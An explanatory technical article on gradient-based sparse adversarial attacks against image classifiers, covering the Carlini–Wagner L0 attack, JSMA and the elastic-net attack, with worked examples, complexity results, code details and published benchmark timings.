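# Gradient-based attacks on image classifiers that limit how many pixels change (L0) or the total change (L1)

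## What a sparse attack looks for, and why counting pixels is hard to optimize

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image and assigns the image one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a small, well-chosen change to an image can make such a network give a wrong label, even though the image looks much the same to a person. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing them.

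A sparse attack changes only a few pixels, often drastically, whereas many other attacks change nearly every pixel by an amount too small to see. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) mentions broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs as physical counterparts of sparse changes, and *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) suggests raindrops that catch the sun on a stop sign. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing classifiers with sparse attacks can expose weaknesses that the more usual tests miss.

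The gradient of a network's output with respect to the image gives the rate at which the output changes as each colour value rises. A gradient-based attack uses these rates to adjust the image until the label changes. This procedure works poorly with a limit on the number of changed pixels, because that number does not vary smoothly. Researchers have tried many ways around this problem: eliminating pixels a few at a time, penalizing the total change, treating the boundary between two labels as flat, cutting each step back to the allowed number of pixels, adjusting a continuous mask, and approximating the count with a smooth function.

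### The classifier and the attacker

These are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters and can compute gradients. Carlini and Wagner argue that this assumption is realistic because an attacker without such access can train a substitute network, attack that, and use the resulting image against the real target. The assumption also suits worst-case testing. A successful attack puts an upper bound on a network's robustness, but a failed one proves much less because a stronger attack might have succeeded.

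Write x for the original image, y for its true label and δ for the perturbation, the difference between the attacked image and the original. For each class j the network computes a score f_j, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, and the classifier picks the class with the largest. The margin compares the true class with its nearest rival:

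m(x + δ) = f_y(x + δ) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x + δ)

If the logit for the true label "frog" is 9 and the highest other logit is 6.5, the margin is 2.5. Any wrong label counts as success in an untargeted attack, so the attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a recent paper on pixel-limited attacks, uses this test.

A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. The difficulty depends on the label, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. Results from targeted and untargeted attacks are not directly comparable, because an untargeted attack is in effect a quick way of attacking every possible target and keeping the result closest to the original image.

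The attacked image must also be a valid image. If colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, this means 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1 for every value, which is called the box constraint. A colour value that starts at 0.8 can rise by only 0.2, whatever the gradient. Stored images are more restrictive because their values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem and round the result. If rounding makes the attack fail, they search nearby whole numbers, changing one pixel value at a time.

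### Measuring the change

Three measures of δ matter here:

- The L0 count, ‖δ‖₀, is the number of entries that are not zero.
- The L1 norm, ‖δ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Strictly speaking the L0 count is not a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves it as it was. The literature calls it one anyway.

If an attack changes one pixel's red, green and blue values from (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) to (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), the perturbation is (0.3, 0, −0.4). Its L1 norm is 0.7 and its L2 norm is 0.5. Its L0 count is 1 if we count pixels and 2 if we count colour values.

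Papers differ on whether to count pixels or colour values. Zhong and Liu treat a pixel as changed if any of its channels has changed. So do Carlini and Wagner, who see little meaning in a limit that lets an attacker alter one colour of a pixel but counts the others as extra changes. The saliency-map attack, an early greedy method, counts three changes when all three colours of a pixel change. Cinà and colleagues also count colour values, so on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, their attack has 3,072 entries to choose from, while a pixel-counting attack has 1,024. A perturbation of 24 colour values might change anywhere from 8 to 24 pixels, so a reader cannot convert one count into the other without seeing the perturbation.

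None of these measures captures what a person would notice, as Carlini and Wagner say of every distance they use. For example, a single bright pixel on a dark background is easy to spot, although its L0 count is only 1.

### Two versions of the problem

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works:

minimize ‖δ‖₀ subject to m(x + δ) < 0 and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

A fixed-budget attack gets a pixel budget k and looks for any success within it, usually by pushing the margin as low as it will go:

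minimize m(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Zhong and Liu write the second problem as maximizing a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true label. Replacing ‖δ‖₀ with ‖δ‖₁ gives the L1 versions of both problems.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points out that a minimum-norm attack needs only one run. Once a tester has the smallest successful perturbation found for each image, they can work out the classifier's accuracy at any budget by counting how many of those perturbations fit within it. A fixed-budget attack has to be run again for each pixel budget k. But it can use the whole budget, so it doesn't need to work on reducing the number of changed pixels below k.

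With the L1 norm and convex constraints, either problem can be turned into a single sum, the norm plus a weighted loss, and adjusting the weight reaches every solution. If the pixel count replaces the norm, some solutions may not be reachable at any weight. *Cardinality Minimization, Constraints, and Regularization* (Tillmann, Bienstock and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a fitting problem in two variables. The best error is 1 with no non-zero entries, 4/5 with one and 0 with two. Adding the count to the error divided by λ gives totals of 1/λ, 1 + 4/(5λ) and 2. The two-entry answer has the lowest total for λ below 1/2, and the empty answer does for λ above 1/2. The one-entry answer never has the lowest total, although it is the best available when the budget is one. An attack that minimizes such a sum could likewise jump from changing too few pixels to changing more than it needs to.

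### Why the count has no useful gradient

Each entry of δ adds 0 to the count if it is exactly zero and 1 otherwise, whether the change is 0.001 or 0.9. The count is therefore flat except at zero, where it jumps. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent on the margin plus the count takes the same steps as gradient descent on the margin alone. Since almost every colour value affects the margin, one ordinary gradient step changes almost every pixel.

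The L1 norm is easier to optimize. Its slope is the same for a change of 0.001 as for a change of 0.5, so a penalty on it keeps shrinking a small change until it reaches exactly zero. The slope of the squared L2 norm shrinks along with the change, so a penalty on that norm tends to leave many small changes in place.

The set of allowed perturbations also makes optimization hard because it is not convex. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, and optimization is easiest over such sets. If the budget is one pixel, an attack may change only the first pixel or only the second, but the average of those two perturbations changes both and exceeds the budget. The attack therefore cannot move in a straight line from one choice of pixel to the other without breaking the limit.

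Large pixel changes also make L0 attacks hard to optimize. An L0 limit doesn't restrict how much each pixel may change, so useful changes often run from one end of the range to the other. A gradient describes the network near the current image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* stresses that a single allowed pixel change is not small, so the gradient may be a poor guide to its effect.

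### How hard the exact answer is

Without a gradient to follow, an attack could try every support (set of pixels to change), but a CIFAR-10 image has about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels. Stanford University's lecture slides *ℓ1-Norm Methods for Convex-Cardinality Problems* give a practical limit of roughly 10 to 15 variables for trying every support, in problems that become convex once the support is fixed. With a neural network, finding the best values for a fixed set of pixels is still a nonconvex problem.

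In general, the problem has no structure that an algorithm could exploit to avoid exhaustive search. Candes and Tao (2004) recall in *Decoding by Linear Programming* that finding the sparsest solution of a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and finding one would settle the P versus NP question.

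Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove a result closer to classifiers in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They ask whether flipping at most k of a model's inputs, each either 0 or 1, can change its output. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, this question is NP-complete. The proof starts from Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing the fewest nodes of a graph so that every edge touches a chosen node. A ReLU network with one input per node can compute whether the inputs set to 1 cover every edge, so the smallest number of flips from all zeros that changes its output is the size of the smallest cover.

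For a linear model, the same question is easy to answer. Barceló and colleagues rank the inputs by how much flipping each one would lower the score, flip the top k, and check whether the output changes. If it does not, no other set of k flips will change it. So the difficulty comes from the network's non-linearity as much as from counting.

Minimizing the total change is also hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest successful L1 perturbation of a ReLU network to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.

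These are worst-case theorems, and a particular trained network may be far more tractable than the networks in the proofs. They do mean that a gradient attack can't guarantee it has found the smallest set of pixels. If it succeeds with 12 pixels, 11 or 5 might have been enough. Showing that no set of k pixels works is a separate task, called verification. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) describes the same obstacle there, a discrete space of exponentially many pixel sets.

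### L1 as a stand-in for the count

The usual alternative to minimizing the count is to minimize the L1 norm, and the Stanford University slides show where this comes from. If every entry of δ must lie between −R and R, minimizing the number of nonzero entries is equivalent to giving each entry a switch z_i that is either 0 or 1, requiring |δ_i| ≤ R·z_i, and minimizing the sum of the switches. If each switch can instead take any value between 0 and 1, its smallest allowed value is |δ_i|/R, and the sum becomes ‖δ‖₁/R. No convex function that stays below the count on this range comes closer to it. If the other constraints are linear, the new problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

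Minimizing the L1 norm instead of the number of nonzero entries sometimes gives the exact answer. Candes and Tao prove that it recovers a sparse vector from a set of linear equations if, roughly, any small group of columns in the equations' matrix behaves almost like perpendicular unit vectors. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For random codes twice as long as the message, where the sparse vector holds the errors, the theorem guarantees recovery when up to about 0.023% of the entries are wrong, while in their experiments recovery worked up to about 17%.

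Attacks on images need not meet the theorem's conditions. A network's margin is not linear in the image. Even if we treat it as linear near x, an untargeted attack gives only one equation, which usually has many one-pixel solutions, so there is no unique sparsest vector to recover. The theorem also has no box constraint. Zhong and Liu also object on empirical grounds, citing experiments by Jiang and colleagues in which attacks under an L1 limit found successful perturbations that were not sparse. They conclude that an attack meant to change few pixels should limit the number of changed pixels directly.

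### A three-pixel example

The two answers differ in a small example with a three-pixel greyscale image and a classifier whose margin is linear. Raising pixel i by δ_i lowers the margin by w_i·δ_i, with weights w = (4, 3, 2.5). The margin starts at 5.2, and for simplicity, the attack succeeds if the margin reaches zero. The first pixel is already bright and can rise by only 0.2, while the other two are black and can rise by 1.

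| | Weight | Room | Largest drop in margin | Fewest pixels | Least L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Pixel 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Pixel 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| L1 norm | | | | 1.88 | 1.76 |

Without the box, the L1 answer would also change as few pixels as possible. Raising pixel 1 by 1.3 removes the margin (4 × 1.3 = 5.2), and no other perturbation does so with a smaller total change. But pixel 1 has room for only 0.2. Clipping the change to that limit leaves a margin of 4.4, so the attack fails. Modas and colleagues saw the same effect on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with an L1 attack that ignored the box. It fooled a VGG-16 network on almost 100% of images while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but the rate fell to 13% once they clipped the images to the valid range.

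With the box in place, no single pixel is enough, since each can give a drop of at most 3. Pixels 2 and 3 together can give 5.5, and no other pair reaches the required 5.2, so the fewest pixels is two. The smallest total change using those two is 1.88, which comes from raising pixel 2 fully and pixel 3 by 0.88.

Minimizing the total change requires a different rule. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the best step for a linear function under both an L1 limit and the box. It sorts the entries by the size of their weights, largest first, and moves each to its bound in turn until the total change reaches the limit, so the last entry may move only part of the way. The same order gives the smallest L1 change that brings the margin to zero. In the example, pixel 1 goes first and removes 0.8, pixel 2 removes 3, and pixel 3 removes the remaining 1.4 with a change of 0.56. The resulting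 perturbation, (0.2, 1, 0.56), has an L1 norm of 1.76 and uses all three pixels. Changing pixel 1 by 0.2 reduces the change needed in pixel 3 by 0.32, which lowers the total change but adds a pixel to the count.

Rescaling the changes resolves the disagreement in this case. When the entries have unequal bounds, the Stanford University slides recommend dividing each change by the largest change allowed at that entry before adding them up. The sum becomes 5δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃, so a full change at any pixel adds 1. Changing pixel 1 now has the least effect per unit of this sum, and the minimum is at (0, 1, 0.88), the two-pixel answer. The minimum value, 1.88, also proves that changing one pixel is not enough, because this weighted sum never exceeds the number of changed pixels.

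Dividing by the room ranks pixels by the largest drop each can give, as Barceló and colleagues do for linear models. An attacker on a real network knows the room of every pixel in advance, but the gradient gives the weights only at the current image, and they can change as soon as a pixel's value changes.

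## Fixing pixels one group at a time: the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack

The L0 attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 starts by letting every pixel change, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which pixels matter. After finding a successful perturbation, it identifies the pixels whose changes contribute least and fixes them permanently at their original values. It then searches for a new successful perturbation using only the remaining pixels, and repeats this until it can no longer find one. Each search uses gradient descent to minimize the L2 norm, so the attack never has to differentiate the pixel count.

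### The inner L2 attack

The inner attack aims for a particular wrong label t. Its loss for a candidate image x′ is

h(x′) = max( max_{j≠t} f_j(x′) − f_t(x′), −κ )

The difference between the logits measures how far the target trails its strongest rival, and it falls below zero once the classifier picks t. The constant κ sets how much further the loss can fall after that, for attackers who want a confident mistake. Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0, so the loss stops falling as soon as the attack succeeds. In an untargeted attack, the margin takes the place of the difference. The attack then solves

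minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·h(x′)

The constant c sets the weight of the penalty for failing to fool the classifier. If c is too small, the objective is lowest near the original image, and the attack fails. In the three-pixel example, where the margin starts at 5.2, the inner attack needs c to be at least 0.58. At c = 0.41, the best perturbation still leaves a margin of 1.28. Any c above 0.58 gives the same successful perturbation, because h can't decrease further once the margin reaches zero. On a real network this threshold is unknown, so the attack starts with a very small c and doubles it until it succeeds.

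Carlini and Wagner use logits because losses built on the softmax probabilities can cause two problems for gradient descent. The first is that cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the classifier grows more confident in the target, so descent may make the perturbation much larger for a slightly better loss. The second is that the gradient can vanish. Defensive distillation, the defence that the paper set out to test, trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first one. In their experiment, distillation raised the average L1 norm of the logits from 5.8 to 482. With logits that large, softmax puts almost all the probability on one label, and the gradient often rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, but the difference between two logits still has a usable gradient.

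A change of variables takes care of the box constraint. The attack writes each colour value as

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and adjusts w, which can be any real number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x′ always lies between 0 and 1, and the attack never has to clip an image that it has already optimized. The price is a slope that flattens near both ends: when a colour value is close to 0 or 1, a change in w barely moves it. Carlini and Wagner optimize w with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Elastic-net attacks, the subject of the next section, add an L1 penalty to the same objective.

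### Taking pixels away

Because a penalty on the squared L2 norm tends to leave many small changes in place, all the sparsity comes from the outer loop:

1. Allow every pixel to change and set c to 10⁻⁴.
2. Run the inner attack on the allowed pixels. If it fails, double c and run it again.
3. If c passes 10¹⁰ without a success, stop and return the last successful image.
4. After a success, take the gradient of h at the attacked image and multiply it by the change at each allowed pixel.
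5. Fix the pixel with the least effect, then return to step 2, starting from the image just found.

The product in step 4 multiplies the gradient, which is the effect per unit of change, by the pixel's perturbation to estimate how much h would rise if the attack restored that pixel to its original value. For a colour pixel, the attack adds the products for the three channels. Carlini and Wagner also tried the simpler rule of fixing the pixel with the smallest change, and it left 1.5 times as many changed pixels. The two rules would agree on a linear model with no limits on pixel values, because the smallest L2 perturbation changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. They can disagree when some pixels reach their limits or when the gradient varies between the original image and the perturbed one.

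Starting each round from the previous solution (a warm start) avoids much of the computation. Fixing one more pixel usually changes the best perturbation only slightly, so gradient descent starts close to the new one.

The main L0 attack before this one, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) of Papernot and colleagues, works in the opposite direction. It starts with no changed pixels and adds them in pairs, choosing each pair to raise the target label's score and lower the combined score of the other labels. Applied to single pixels, the rule picks the pixel p with the largest −α_p·β_p among those with α_p > 0 and β_p < 0, where α_p is the slope of the target's logit and β_p is the sum of the slopes of all the other logits. Carlini and Wagner point out that this treats all the other labels as equally important. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 but also raise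 the least likely label's logit by 15, JSMA can reject that pixel, even though the least likely label is too far behind to overtake the target.

Carlini and Wagner argue that removing pixels uses better information than adding them, because a working attack shows which changes are unnecessary, whereas building an attack up requires guessing which pixels will become useful later. Measurements in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* support this argument on ImageNet. On four robust models, the same gradient-times-change score had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with how much removing a pixel actually weakened the attack, while the correlation for the gradient's ranking of pixels to add was only 0.06 to 0.12. The removal score did worse on CIFAR-10, with a correlation of at most 0.25 on seven of twelve models.

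### The three-pixel example

The smallest L2 perturbation that removes the margin of 5.2 is (0.2, 0.866, 0.721). Pixel 1 has the largest weight but reaches its limit at 0.2, so the other two pixels change in proportion to their weights to remove the remaining 4.4.

| | Change | Weight × change | After fixing pixel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Pixel 2 | 0.866 | 2.60 | 1 |
| Pixel 3 | 0.721 | 1.80 | 0.88 |

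Pixel 1 contributes least, so the attack fixes it and solves again. The new perturbation is (0, 1, 0.88). Pixel 2 now contributes 3 and pixel 3 contributes 2.2, so the attack fixes pixel 3. That leaves only pixel 2, which can remove at most 3, so the inner attack fails however large c becomes. The attack returns (0, 1, 0.88), the best two-pixel answer.

An attack that added pixels in order of weight would do worse here. It would start with pixel 1, which removes 0.8, then raise pixel 2, bringing the total removed to 3.8, and would still need pixel 3.

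The rule as printed in the paper gives a different result because it fixes the pixel with the smallest signed product, argmin g_i·δ_i, where g is the gradient of h. Helpful changes lower h, so the most helpful one has the most negative product. In the example the products are −0.8, −2.6 and −1.8, so the printed rule fixes pixel 2, the most useful of the three. Pixels 1 and 3 can lower h by only 3.3 between them, so the attack would stop at once with all three pixels changed. The surrounding text makes clear that Carlini and Wagner mean the pixel with the least effect.

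### What the released code does

Carlini (2016) settles the question of the sign in *l0_attack.py*, which multiplies the absolute change by the absolute gradient and fixes the pixels with the smallest products. Unlike the paper, the code takes the gradient of the whole objective, including the squared distance, and takes it with respect to w instead of the colour values.

This matters more than it may seem to. The code counts an attack as successful when the target leads by about 0.01 in logits, and it computes the scores only then. By that time h is normally at its floor, where its gradient is zero, so the squared distance supplies all the rest. For a greyscale pixel with change δ and attacked value v, the score comes to

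4δ²·v(1 − v)

Nothing in this formula depends on the classifier. It ranks pixels by the size of their changes, with a discount for values near black or white. The released ranking is closer to the simple rule that Carlini and Wagner rejected than to the one they describe. It also gives a score of almost zero to a pixel that the attack has pushed all the way from black to white, even though that pixel may account for most of the attack's effect.

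In the three-pixel example, the code still reaches the right answer. Pixel 1 starts at 0.8 and ends at its limit of 1, so it scores about zero, compared with 0.35 for pixel 2 and 0.42 for pixel 3. The code therefore fixes pixel 1 first. In the next round, pixel 2 is at its limit, so the code fixes it and tries the attack with pixel 3 alone, which fails, as it would with pixel 2 alone.

For colour images, Carlini's code by default adds up a pixel's three channel changes before taking the absolute value, so a rise in one channel cancels a fall in another. If a pixel's red value rises by 0.3 and its blue value falls by 0.4, the code ranks the pixel as having changed by 0.1, although its channels have changed by 0.7 in total.

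The paper's formula fixes one pixel per round, while the code can fix several. The code fixes pixels in order of increasing score and stops once it has fixed at least 0.3√n, where n is the number of pixels currently changed. It can fix up to 10 pixels in a round when all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image are changed, up to 3 when 100 are changed, and 1 when 11 or fewer are changed. Even at these maximum rates, going from 1,024 changed pixels to 13 takes about 170 rounds, assuming the inner attack changes every pixel it is allowed to.

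The code often fixes pixels even more slowly, because it also ends a round after fixing any pixel with a score above 0.01. A mid-grey pixel reaches that score with a change of only 0.1. *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_l0* (Villalba, 2020) is a reimplementation from Johns Hopkins University that also handles speech. In a comment, Villalba complains that this threshold makes the attack remove one sample at a time, which is too slow for audio.

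| | Paper | Code by Carlini | Code by Villalba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of c | 10⁻⁴ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁶ | 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁶ |
| Adam steps for each c | 10,000 | up to 1,000 | up to 10,000 |
| Most pixels or samples fixed per round | 1 | 0.3√n, rounded up | n/2, rounded up |
| Ends a round early after | – | a score above 0.01 | a score above half the largest |

By default, both programs stop the inner attack at its first success, so the perturbation they score may not be the smallest one for that set of pixels. Carlini's code also keeps the current value of c from one round to the next unless the user chooses to reduce it. This saves time in successful rounds, but the final round has to fail at every remaining value of c before the attack stops. If c is about 1 by then, the last round alone takes 21,000 steps.

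### Why elimination can miss the smallest set

Carlini and Wagner describe the final set of pixels as minimal but possibly not the smallest. It may not even be minimal, because it can include a pixel that isn't needed. A linear classifier with two pixels shows this. Suppose the margin is 2.1, pixel A has a weight of 4 and can rise by at most 0.5, and pixel B has a weight of 2.2 and can rise by at most 1. Raising B alone can remove 2.2 from the margin, so one pixel is enough. The smallest L2 perturbation, however, raises A by 0.40 and B by 0.22, which removes 1.61 and 0.49. The attack fixes B, finds that A can remove only 2, and returns both pixels without ever trying to fix A instead.

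The score measures what a pixel contributes at its current change, but a sparse attack should choose pixels by what they could contribute at their largest change. These can differ most in the early rounds, when a thousand pixels might each change slightly and the attack permanently discards some based on tiny contributions. Before the remaining changes become large, the attack may already have discarded a pixel that would be among the best five at its largest change.

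The early choices are riskier on a neural network because it is non-linear. The effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others, so a pixel that looks useless alongside 900 small changes may be valuable alongside 10 large ones. The score also extrapolates linearly from the attacked image back to the pixel's original value, which can be badly wrong when the change is large. *AutoAdversary* (2022) makes the related criticism that this attack and several others treat the choice of pixels and the attack as separate steps.

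The stopping rule can also end the search too soon. When the code fixes two pixels together and the next inner attack fails, it returns the previous solution without checking whether fixing only one of them would have worked. A failed inner attack might also have succeeded from another starting point.

Tests on real networks confirm that the sets can be far from the smallest. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) compared several attacks on one network, using the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every correctly classified image and changed a median of 11 pixels. CornerSearch, the paper's own attack, uses no gradients and succeeded on 99.56% with a median of 2. It sets each pixel in turn to the eight extreme colours, ranks these changes by their effect on the logits, and tries random combinations that favour the highest-ranked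 ones. This measures the effect of changing each pixel to its extremes, which the Carlini–Wagner attack does not measure when it eliminates pixels.

### Results in 2016 and 2017

The attack was a large improvement when it appeared. Carlini and Wagner tested it on the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. On ImageNet they used 1,000 images that the Inception v3 network classified correctly. JSMA-Z is the version of JSMA that uses logits, and JSMA-F uses the softmax probabilities. The figures are mean L0 counts over successful attacks.

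| | Carlini–Wagner L0 | JSMA-Z | JSMA-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest target | 8.5 | 20 | 17 |
| MNIST, random target | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| MNIST, hardest target | 33 | 180 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target | 5.9 | 20 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 13 | 58 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest target | 24 | 150 | 240 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 48 | no success | no success |
| ImageNet, random target | 410 | no success | no success |
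| ImageNet, least likely target | 5,200 | no success | no success |

The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded every time. The MNIST figures in the table are pixel counts, since each MNIST pixel has a single value. The CIFAR-10 figures may be counts of colour values instead, because Carlini and Wagner relaxed their usual pixel count when comparing their attack with those that treat the colour channels separately.

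In the ImageNet rows, the number of pixels changed depends heavily on the choice of target. An Inception v3 image has 89,401 pixels, so 48 pixels are about 0.05% of the image and 5,200 are almost 6%. Carlini and Wagner recorded JSMA as failing in these rows because searching all pairs of colour values would take about 2³⁶ operations per step. In an earlier draft, they ran a modified, untargeted version of JSMA, which succeeded on 95% of images and changed a mean of 109 pixels, compared with 45.5 for their own attack.

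Defensive distillation had reduced the reported success of JSMA on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%. The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack still succeeded on every image against distilled networks. With random targets, it needed an average of 19 changes on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10, barely more than on ordinary networks. Distillation had therefore weakened JSMA without making the networks much more robust.

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack ran 2 to 10 times slower than their version of JSMA, which they had made 50 times faster than the original. They gave no exact times because they had parallelized only some of the attacks and thought an unfair comparison was worse than none. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which they considered fast enough for a real attacker.

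### Later tests and the cost of a run

Others did publish times, which are less favourable. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, timed targeted attacks on 100 images from each collection using a GTX 1080 graphics card. Croce and Hein timed untargeted attacks on other networks. All times are in seconds per image.

| Attack | Timed by | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
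|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | *Feature Squeezing* | 69–75 | 367–426 | 608–979 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | *Feature Squeezing* | 0.3–0.4 | 10–12 | 21–29 |
| JSMA | *Feature Squeezing* | 0.8–1.0 | 8.4–13.6 | out of memory |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | Croce and Hein | 300 | 283 | not run |
| SparseFool | Croce and Hein | 2.5 | 1.0 | 17 |
| CornerSearch | Croce and Hein | 9.8 | 3.6 | 953 |

In the first set of timings, the L0 attack took 31 to 86 times as long as JSMA, compared with 2 to 10 times in the original paper. Part of the difference probably comes from the settings, since *Feature Squeezing* tuned the attacks to produce confident mistakes. On colour images, the L0 attack also took about 30 to 35 times as long as the L2 attack. Carlini and Wagner had described the two as about equally fast on small images when the L2 attack runs from a single starting point, but their L2 code processes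 hundreds of images at once, while their L0 code processes one at a time.

With the extra time, the L0 attack changed 1.9% to 2.4% of the pixels on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.9% to 9.8% for JSMA. On MNIST, both attacks changed around 5% of the pixels, but the L0 attack succeeded on every image, while JSMA succeeded on only 48% to 71%.

Croce and Hein found the attack weaker than the original paper had reported. On MNIST it succeeded on 87.9% of images and changed a mean of 46 pixels, and on CIFAR-10 it changed a mean of 16.6. Their attacks were untargeted, so they should have needed fewer pixels than the original paper's means of 16 and 13 for random targets. Croce and Hein used a different network and an implementation from the CleverHans library, so the gap may reflect the software or its settings as much as the method. In their comparison, SparseFool changed a similar number of pixels on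 CIFAR-10, a mean of 16.1, in less than a hundredth of the time.

The sparse images are also easy to repair if the attacker does not expect the defence. In *Feature Squeezing*, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed the most-altered colour value by an average of 0.65 to 0.71 on CIFAR-10, and the isolated bright and dark spots resemble salt-and-pepper noise. A 2-by-2 median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, raised accuracy on these images from 0% to between 85% and 88%. The attacks did not account for the filter, so these figures do not measure how well it would work against an attacker who included it in the optimization.

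By November 2026, researchers were comparing new sparse attacks with methods other than the Carlini–Wagner attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes Carlini–Wagner as earlier work that prunes an L2 solution, but makes its comparisons with newer attacks that either work within a fixed pixel budget or minimize a smooth version of the number of changed pixels.

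## Adding an L1 penalty: elastic-net attacks

The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack has to solve one L2 problem after another to reduce the number of changed pixels. An L1 penalty can return pixels to their original values during a single run. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added such a penalty to the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. They named the result the elastic-net attack, or EAD, after a regression method that mixes the same two penalties to select useful variables. The attack solves

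minimize c·h(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Here h is the Carlini–Wagner loss, c is its weight, and β is the weight of the L1 term, which measures the total change. If β = 0, the objective is the same as the L2 attack's. The two attacks still use different solvers, but their results are close. On MNIST with random targets, the mean L1 norm is 22.6 for EAD at β = 0 and 22.5 for the L2 attack.

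### From the penalty to soft thresholding

Ordinary gradient descent works badly on the L1 norm because the norm has a kink at zero. Descent on β|δ| moves a change δ towards zero by a fixed amount at each step. If δ is 0.0004 and that amount is 0.001, δ alternates between −0.0006 and 0.0004 and never reaches zero.

EAD avoids this by splitting the objective in two. It takes a gradient step on the smoother part, g = c·h + ‖δ‖₂², and then handles the L1 term exactly. Suppose the gradient step proposes a change u at one colour value. The attack replaces u with the change d that minimizes

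½(d − u)² + τ|d|

The first term keeps d close to the proposal, and the second charges for the size of the change. For positive d the slope is d − u + τ, which is zero at d = u − τ. This solution is positive only if u is greater than τ. In the same way, the answer is u + τ if u is less than −τ. If u lies between −τ and τ, the sum rises in both directions from zero, so the best change is none at all. All three cases fit in one formula, the soft-thresholding rule:

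d = sign(u)·max(|u| − τ, 0)

Suppose τ = 0.05 and a pixel's original value is 0.40. If the gradient step moves the pixel to 0.47, the rule cuts the change from 0.07 to 0.02 and the pixel becomes 0.42. If the step moves it to 0.43, the pixel goes back to exactly 0.40. To satisfy the box constraint, we only need to clip the result to the valid range. This gives the best valid change because the sum above is convex in d.

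A pixel that returns to its original value can change again later if its gradient becomes large enough, whereas the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack never changes a pixel again once it has fixed it.

### The full attack

Chen and colleagues repeat this step with momentum, and search over c in an outer loop:

1. Set c to 0.001, and set both the current image x₀ and a second image y₀ to the original.
2. Compute the gradient of g at y_k and take a step of size α_k, starting from α₀ = 0.01.
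3. Apply soft thresholding to the changes and clip the result. This gives x_{k+1}.
4. Set y_{k+1} = x_{k+1} + k/(k + 3)·(x_{k+1} − x_k).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 1,000 iterations, keeping every image that the classifier gives the target label.
6. Raise c if no image succeeded and lower it otherwise, then start again from the original image. Stop after nine values of c.
7. Return the best of the successful images.

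Without step 4, this is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). Step 4 makes it the accelerated version, FISTA, which Beck and Teboulle published in 2009. The step moves y beyond the newest image in the direction of the last move, by a factor k/(k + 3) that grows from 0 towards 1. For convex problems, FISTA's error bound after k iterations shrinks as 1/k², compared with 1/k for ISTA. A neural network's loss is not convex, so neither guarantee applies here. The whole search takes 9,000 gradients per image.

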